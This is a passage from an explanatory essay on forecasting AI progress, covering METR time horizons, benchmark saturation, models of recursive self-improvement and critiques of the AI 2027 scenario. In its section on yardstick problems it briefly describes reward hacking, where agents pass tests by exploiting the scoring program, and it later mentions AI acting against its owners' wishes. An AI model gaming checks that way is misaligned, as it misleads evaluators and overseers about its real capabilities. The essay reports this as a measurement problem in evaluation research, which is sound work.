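| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 10 |

At 20 years, four-fifths of the squared error comes from misjudging the drift at the start. With 16 years of changes instead of five, the total falls from 100 to 45. The full formula also multiplies everything by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because the forecaster has to estimate K as well. This factor doubles the totals in the table but adds only about 15% when m is 16. For solar panels K is about 0.15, so even without the doubling, a 20-year forecast from five years of changes would typically miss by a factor of about 4.5 in either direction.

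For the hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, many of them chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they took six consecutive years of data, forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the length of the forecast at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explain the gap by letting each year's shock partly carry over into the next. They chose the strength of this carry-over to match the errors, so the resulting good fit is weaker evidence than a good fit to new data would have been. At the longest ranges, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

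With this adjustment and 33 years of solar data, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. Such a probability is far more useful than a trend line alone. The hindcasts probably overstate the method's accuracy, though, because they include only technologies that improved, which can be identified only in hindsight. The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include nuclear power, which a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave out.

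### Time or experience

Farmer and Lafond's model is a general form of Moore's law, in which improvement depends only on the date. The main alternative is Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aeroplane production, which holds that cost falls by a constant fraction each time the total number of units made doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two laws on 51 technologies. Wright's law had a considerable advantage because its forecasts used the amounts that manufacturers actually went on to produce, but it did only slightly better. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction.

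The reason is that production of most of these goods grew exponentially, and a running total is smoother than yearly figures, so the logarithm of cumulative production rose at an almost constant rate. For solar panels, it rose by 0.318 a year, and the logarithm of cost fell by 0.38 for each unit of that rise. Multiplying the two gives a fall in the logarithm of cost of 0.121 a year, the same as the estimate made directly from dates.

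Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the rate of production changes. If making solar panels is what makes them cheaper, a government can bring the price down sooner by buying more of them. If the price simply falls with time, buying more will not speed it up. Lafond and colleagues stress that their data do not settle which is right, partly because a lower price may itself cause people to buy more. The same problem arises in AI, where spending has grown along with capability. Anyone who extrapolates capability by date is therefore assuming that spending will keep growing. Predicting what would happen if that growth stopped requires a model of what causes progress.

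### When the trend itself changes

A structural break is a lasting change in the drift. Suppose the natural logarithm of a cost has fallen by 0.10 a year for decades, and the fall slows to 0.05 a year just after a forecast is published. Twenty years later, the forecast is too low by 20 × 0.05 = 1.0, a factor of 2.7, even without any random shocks. Collecting more old data does not help, because all of it comes from before the break. Later forecasts will also be less accurate if they average over a long history that includes years before the break.

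Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their records and left them in, so their measured errors already include the effects of those breaks. They conclude that breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting pointless. In their data, longer histories gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 years, which suggests that most of the drifts were fairly steady. This is reassuring for technologies with long records, such as polystyrene, but AI's record is much shorter.

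### Measuring AI by the length of a task

AI has no obvious counterpart to dollars per watt, but METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, has proposed one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

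METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models, describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks with the same instructions as the AI. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
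3. It runs the model six times on each task.
4. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of task length.
5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If L is the task length, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂L))

so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂L = a/b. The number b says how steeply success falls each time the task gets twice as long. Here are some of the values that METR (2026) published in January:

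| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Its measurement for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on its existing tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* displays the same measurements, taken directly from METR, so it does not independently confirm them.

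METR's newest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes a task set that now includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand and rounded.

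### One set of measurements, three dates

How fast the horizon grows depends on where the trend line starts. In its January table, METR gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These figures predate the March correction. Suppose somebody wants to know when the horizon will reach a working month, or about 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, that is a rise by a factor of 13.9, or 3.8 doublings:

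| Trend since | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 24½ months | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |

Every row uses the same starting point and target, so the thirteen-month spread comes entirely from the choice of window. If the drift has been constant since 2019, the longest window is best because it averages out the most noise. If progress sped up for good around 2024, including older data makes the estimated trend too slow. Choosing a row therefore implies a position on whether there has been a structural break.

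The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. On the new set it is 89, mainly because the estimates for old models fell and those for new ones rose. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new set is an improvement but acknowledges that it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend. With a doubling time of 109 days, the trend would reach tasks that take a working month in 13 to 14 months instead of 11.

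The November figure allows a rough check. OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, about seven months after Opus 4.6. If "about a working week" means 40 hours, the horizon doubled 1.7 times in that period, or once every four months. At the 196-day doubling time, the same growth would have taken more than eleven months, so this is evidence against the slowest row of the table. But it is only one data point, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. If the true figure were 30 hours, the doubling time would be more than five months.

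### Problems with the yardstick

Time horizon measurements are least reliable for the most capable models. The tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report (METR, 2026). The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. For Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval is more than four times the bottom. That gap is just over two doublings, or about six months of progress even on the fastest trend.

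A critical essay, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the models of the time, so getting one or two more right would noticeably raise a model's horizon. Most of them were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. The essay argues that because METR's chart measures exactly what the companies are working on, progress elsewhere may be slower. It does not claim that the companies are trying to look good on the chart.

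METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, though it had less reliable data for many of them. Time horizons grew exponentially at similar rates across these domains, but their lengths were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The similar trends make it less likely that exponential growth is peculiar to programming, but they don't justify applying a date forecast for programming to another field, because the horizons differ so much in length.

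Another difficulty is that AI agents sometimes pass a test by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review and rescore where necessary. Their decisions can change the result considerably. Suppose a model appears to have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, but reviewers find that a fifth of its successes at every task length were cheats. Counting those as failures lowers a 62.5% success rate to 50%, so the model's 50% horizon falls to the task length where METR's original curve showed 62.5%, which is just under 10 hours.

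The gap between 50% and 80% reliability causes confusion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces a version of METR's chart that gives Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability and 4 hours at 80%. Which figure matters depends on the use. An attacker who can easily try again may accept a system that works half the time, but a company that leaves one to run its payroll will not.

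Letting a model retry a task it failed doesn't always help. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the set.

The 80% horizon also depends on how well a model does on hard tasks. METR (2026) explains that the logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, which must fit the easy and hard tasks together. Improvement on hard tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower a model's 80% horizon, even if the model has not become worse at any task. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones would distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar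 to each other.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. METR defends an exponential because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, and METR itself notes that small differences in the data would imply very different ceilings for such a curve. The lack of a slowdown so far is therefore weak evidence about whether one will come before the horizon reaches a month.

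### Tests that run out

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, so their trends must stop at 100%. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was almost completely solved about 14 months after its launch in July 2025. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score was about 5% at launch and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%. The first score was on 50 problems and the second on the 43 that remained after Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, corrected errors in it. OpenAI, in *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the result to 98% and describes the test as saturated. The errors can't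 account for a rise of that size, but they make it hard to say how fast the rise was. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extending a trend in July 2025, because the only score available then was the initial 5%.

A score also depends on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that this result relied on software specific to the company, and that the score on the neutral version was 62.7%. A forecaster who plotted 99.9% next to older scores from the neutral version would exaggerate the trend. METR saw a similar but smaller effect when it changed its testing software. On the same tasks, its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and its estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. The confidence intervals overlapped widely,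 however.

One way around saturation is to combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, also from Epoch AI, uses results from many benchmarks to place models on a single scale, so harder tests can still distinguish models once they max out the easier ones. GPT-4 scores about 126 on it, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024.

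Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At fourteen points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for the trend since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule comes from models METR had already measured. Applying it to more capable models is another extrapolation.

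### Benchmark tasks and real work

Naam mainly objects that none of these charts describes what AI can do in actual work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models succeed at tasks that employees give them. From these data, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and sixteen minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert capability scores into METR-style horizons are 41 times higher than Google's figure and 33 times higher than OpenAI's.

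METR concedes much of this in its answers to common questions. Its tasks are cleaner than real work. They need no background knowledge of a project, so the human times are those of a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would be faster, by up to a factor of ten according to Naam, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work.

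The two sides largely agree that real work is harder, but they differ over what this means for the future. If real-world horizons are 33 times shorter but grow at the same rate, they are five doublings behind. Doubling every 131 days, they would reach today's benchmark figures in about 22 months. Naam accepts this arithmetic but argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmarks between June and October 2026. If that continues, the delay will get longer every month.

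This is a strong objection, though four months at one company is a short record. Employees also decide which tasks to hand over. If they give better models harder tasks, the success rate at a given length could stay flat while the models improve. Naam's data cover the kind of work that matters most for forecasting AI progress, so it is worth collecting more.

The November update supports the same conclusion for one kind of work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Such training is harder when success is hard to define or takes a long time to show, as in choosing a research direction. A trend measured on the first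 kind of task may not hold for the second.

### A possible break at Anthropic

Naam thinks the benchmark trends are too fast, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that progress at Anthropic has accelerated. METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's scores for its own models, including three unreleased ones, began to rise about twice as steeply around October 2025. METR puts the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times for tasks that are easy to measure.

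If that is a lasting break, the earlier table is out of date. If the 131-day trend sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3, it would reach a working month in 5 to 13 months instead of 16. But a break found after one year is hard to distinguish from a run of favourable shocks, which under Farmer and Lafond's model would permanently raise the level without changing the drift.

Whether the acceleration lasts depends on its cause. Rodriguez reports that METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation, and that its best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Outsiders can't settle this by checking METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could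 help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they did for the January table, which used public data.

### From a capability trend to a danger

If METR's horizon reaches a working month in June 2027, a model could complete, about half the time, self-contained software tasks that take an outsider a month. Even predicting whether this would speed up AI research requires more information. METR points out that it would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing the rest themselves.

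Extending a measured trend to physical or political harm is harder. Sarma and colleagues recommend judging a new capability by whether it changes an existing risk, such as the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity or the effectiveness of safeguards in biosecurity. A model that finds software flaws twice as fast helps both the criminal trying to break into a system and the owner trying to repair it. Who gains depends on who gets the model first and how quickly owners install repairs. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, so its trend provides some evidence about one side of that contest. The tasks have very little bearing on whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen.

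Sarma and colleagues also suggest thresholds at which governments should reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. Forecasters can use a trend to help estimate when that will happen. To forecast extinction, they must also estimate how likely it is that somebody misuses such a system or that it acts against its owners' wishes, that people fail to stop it, and that humanity never recovers. METR's chart doesn't provide probabilities for any of these events.

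## Modelling the causes of AI progress

A trend line leaves out the causes of progress, so it cannot show whether the speed-up at Anthropic will last. A causal model includes them, so a forecaster can ask how the trend would change if one of them changed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), an AI model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model. Software efficiency rises whenever researchers find a way to reach the same capability with less calculation.

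They cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold. By their figures, a tenfold increase in either adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Compute growth of 4.5-fold a year would add 9.8 points a year and threefold software growth would add 7.2, for a total of 17. Epoch AI measured 14, so these figures look roughly right.

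If money or electricity runs short and training compute stops growing, the model predicts a gain of about seven points a year instead of seventeen. The gain would probably be even smaller, because laboratories also need chips for the experiments that improve software. If AI systems start doing the research themselves, software may improve faster and scores may rise more quickly. Extending a trend line doesn't provide either of these conditional forecasts, but using the model requires the forecaster to be right about the causes as well as the measurements.

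### From brains to dates

For several years the best-known model of this kind was one that Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated as a draft in 2020. She asked when somebody would be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her calculation went roughly like this:

1. Estimate how many calculations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
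2. Halve that number every two to three years, as algorithms improve.
3. Double the number of calculations a dollar buys about every two and a half years.
4. Assume that the largest training run costs about $1 billion in 2025, and that spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of US economic output.
5. For each year, find the probability that the affordable amount of calculation covers the requirement.

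The median came out at around 2050.

The result depends mostly on the first step. Nobody knew how much computation would be required, so Cotra took reference points from biology. A human brain might perform the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds to reach the age of thirty, which gives 10²⁴ calculations for one lifetime of learning. At the other extreme, adding up the activity of every nervous system in our evolutionary history gives about 10⁴¹. Cotra put little weight on either extreme. For most of her estimates in between, she assumed an artificial network about as powerful as a brain and calculated how much training it would need. The answer depends heavily on whether the network gets feedback on its performance within seconds or only after months.

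The lowest and highest reference points differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 doublings. At Cotra's long-run rates, better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending together provide about 1.3 doublings a year, so moving from the lowest point to the highest delays the forecast date by about 43 years, even ignoring the cap on spending. The model also assumes that a lack of computing power is what holds AI developers back, and that they will know how to use it once they have enough. Armstrong and Sotala had criticised predictions of the form "Moore's law, hence AI" for this reason. Cotra at least stated the assumption and spread her probability over many possible requirements.

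Cotra's growth rates were too slow. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite amount to about 3.75 doublings a year, which would cover the same gap in 15 years. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, and by early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from forecasting models based on computing power were in the 2030s. There has been much less progress on estimating how much computation is required. Laboratories have trained AI models with well over 10²⁴ calculations without setting off an industrial revolution, which counts against the lowest reference point, taken literally, but the others remain untested.

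### When AI does the research

In Cotra's model, software improves at a steady pace however capable AI becomes. But if AI systems help write the next generation of AI software, the pace should depend on how capable those systems are. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this does not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

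The balance between these two effects can be put into a single number. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, meaning all the research anyone has done so far. To double efficiency once, researchers must multiply cumulative research by 2^(1/r), so every doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency also doubles the speed of research. Each doubling therefore takes

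2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 39 months | 53 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1, even though AI is doing all the work. At r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. That is physically impossible, so r would have to fall eventually, but by then software might be thousands of times more efficient.

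Unfortunately, the best available estimate of r is about 1, the border between doublings that speed up and doublings that slow down. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and Cunningham and colleagues take both to be about threefold a year. They also list estimates of software growth of 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training in the largest models and tenfold for the whole training process. With the same growth in research effort, the lower estimate would give an r of 0.83, with each doubling taking 15% longer than the last, and the higher would give 2.1, with each taking 30% less time.

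Research effort is also hard to measure, because it combines researchers, chips for experiments and chips for running AI agents, and the laboratories do not publish how they divide their budgets among these. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would make r lower for any given rate of software progress.

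### Does the loop sustain itself?

AI does only part of the research, and a more capable model does not speed up all of it in proportion. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even if the number of people and chips stays the same. By their estimate, a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the capabilities index. To keep the loop going at r = 1, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by another 1%, or about 15% per full point.

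Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer version made its research 15% more productive. Nobody has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, though it seems to be getting stronger.

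This conclusion is fragile. If software improves tenfold a year, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and the loop is already past it. But that growth rate fits the other data poorly. Together with the growth in compute, it would have raised the index by about 25 points a year instead of the 14 that Epoch AI measured. Averaging the fourfold gain over all 16 points is a bigger worry. If AI was no help over the first seven points and the whole gain came from the last nine, the current figure is about 15% a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to matter more than the last. Two of them, in a METR (2026) note, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

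Watching for acceleration in the trend may not settle the question in time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a measure, similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, of whether each improvement leads to more or less than one further improvement of the same size. It finds that AI development can cross the threshold before any acceleration becomes visible, and that progress can be fast without crossing it. In the table, the second doubling at r = 1.2 takes 10.7 months instead of 12, and existing benchmarks are far too noisy to reveal a difference of six weeks.

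### Where the loop could stall

A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development may start strongly and then stall. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use half the computation, and AI is good at improving only the second. Even if AI cuts that stage's computation by a factor of a thousand, the whole run will still need about half as much computation as before. After that burst, progress stops until somebody improves the first stage. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

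*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks everything within its reach, but we can't infer much from this about how well it will do with the fruit higher up. Similarly, we would expect an early rise in output from AI agents whether their reach will keep growing or they have nearly run out of work they can do.

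Computing power could also hold the process back. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements to algorithms helped mainly at large scale. If that continues, a sudden supply of better algorithms would help little until companies had the chips to use them. A shortage of good training data might have a similar effect, though those who expect a rapid acceleration can answer that AI could also help design training data. Cunningham and colleagues do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming.

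They think an acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow, easily checked abilities such as programming and mathematics. These abilities help improve algorithms, so AI could speed up its own development for some time without much effect on the wider economy. A government that waited for signs in productivity or employment figures could therefore miss the acceleration. A fast acceleration would also leave less time to develop and test safeguards between one generation of models and the next.

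### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence about AI's part in AI research comes from the companies doing that research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people first wrote all the code, then used chatbots for short snippets, and now use agents that write and edit entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic says that Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent. Anthropic also reports that each engineer merges about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. When the company compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the human 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

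OpenAI has published a chart of how much its researchers spend on coding agents. Willison (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

All these figures are self-reported, and none of them measures r or the productivity gain per index point. The count of merged lines goes up if the AI writes longer code. Spending could rise because agents are useful, or because they are new and nobody has set a budget. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, but winning 64% of comparisons could make research much faster or barely faster. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If the true figure at Anthropic were 2 instead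 of 4, the gain per index point would be just over 4%, far from the threshold.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides some evidence from outside the companies. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and that METR estimated each further 1% took people about 16 hours of work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised version, and their contributions were small. The test is difficult because people had already found the easy improvements. It covers only one small model, but it measures discoveries, unlike counts of code.

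### AI 2027, a scenario with dates

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, the scenario on one side of the debate with Kapoor and Narayanan. In the scenario, AI companies automate programming and then research, superintelligence arrives in 2027, and governments' choices determine whether humanity survives. The group supported the scenario with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would appear, meaning an AI that does the programming work of a leading company's best engineers far faster and more cheaply.

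The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizon, at 80% reliability. It starts at 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Two of the authors, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, and they chose very differently: ten years for Lifland, a month and a half for Jurkovic. Each then gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and 40% to a "superexponential" curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Taking a working year as 2,000 hours, these choices give:

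| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

Finally, the model shortens all these times to allow for AI speeding up research. The second method, which the authors preferred, starts from the date when AI would match the best human experts on a set of machine-learning tasks. It then adds time to close several gaps between those tasks and real work.

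titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the code. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, objects most strongly to the superexponential curve. Its doubling times add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so it reaches an infinite horizon within four years wherever it starts. A reader tried the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 billionths of a second, and the single most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The authors had not allowed for any uncertainty in the 10%. It has about the same effect as setting r to 1.18, yet it was separate from the allowance for AI-assisted research, so the model counted two accelerations.

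Running the model backwards implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. In the second method, the authors fitted a curve to test results, but the simulation used dates they had chosen by judgement. titotal also drew six curves through METR's eleven data points, each with a plausible rationale, and the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

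Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding the errors and said that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. In a longer reply, they said a bug had caused the model's poor results when it was run backward in time. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic had found moved the simpler method's median forecast for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. It also cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. They defended the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches.

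That argument is a reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually. The forecast for 2027 also needed the steepening to have begun in 2025 and to amount to 10% per doubling, and the argument doesn't establish either. The authors also replied that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building the model, but many readers took its graphs for measurements.

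### Grading and revising the forecast

Futurists rarely check their predictions, but in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's predictions for 2025, and they updated the assessment later in the year. They now judge that AI is progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they include and how they combine them. They think the scenario was right about the automation of coding in early 2026. It was wrong about China, which had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026. They have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began, which makes the real pace harder to compare with the predicted one. They have some freedom over such choices when grading their own work, but the record is public and anyone can redo the assessment.

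Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the authors had postponed the end of the world. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that 2027 had been their single most likely year, not the year by which they gave an even chance. When some of the probability stretches far into the future, the median comes later than the most likely year. Their medians for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, have moved as follows:

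| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In April 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier again, and a later update brought them slightly closer still. The two men's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and four years apart in January 2026. Their growing agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because they work together and share a model, and Lifland says one of his revisions came partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

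### Finding the assumption that matters

Their later update forecasts when AI will automate coding from three measures: the time horizon, the leading AI company's revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. The combined forecast gives the speed-up the most weight. They write that the time horizon has large weaknesses because it is unclear what horizon full automation needs and people disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially. In a simple version of the speed-up method, Kokotajlo assumes that AI currently makes coding at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

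None of the three inputs has been validated, but changing them one at a time shows which ones matter. Raising the speed-up needed for full automation from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast. The present speed-up matters far more. If it is 4, as Anthropic's staff say, automation is 13 months away. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest credible value, automation is 44 months away. Finding out how much AI is helping programmers now is therefore more useful than debating exactly what full automation means.

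A model can serve this purpose even if nobody believes the date it gives. Cotra's calculation showed that the forecast date depended on the training requirement, which nobody knew how to measure. The newer models depend on quantities that laboratories could measure this year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest running experiments that vary the capability of the AI available to researchers, and publishing how much compute goes to AI agents. An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

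Sarma and colleagues also suggest that governments revise their plans when AI automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic has already passed this threshold if automation is measured by the share of code that AI writes, but AI did not come close in the NanoGPT test. A government that adopts the threshold will have to decide in advance which kind of measure to use.

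## Asking experts, skilled forecasters and AI systems

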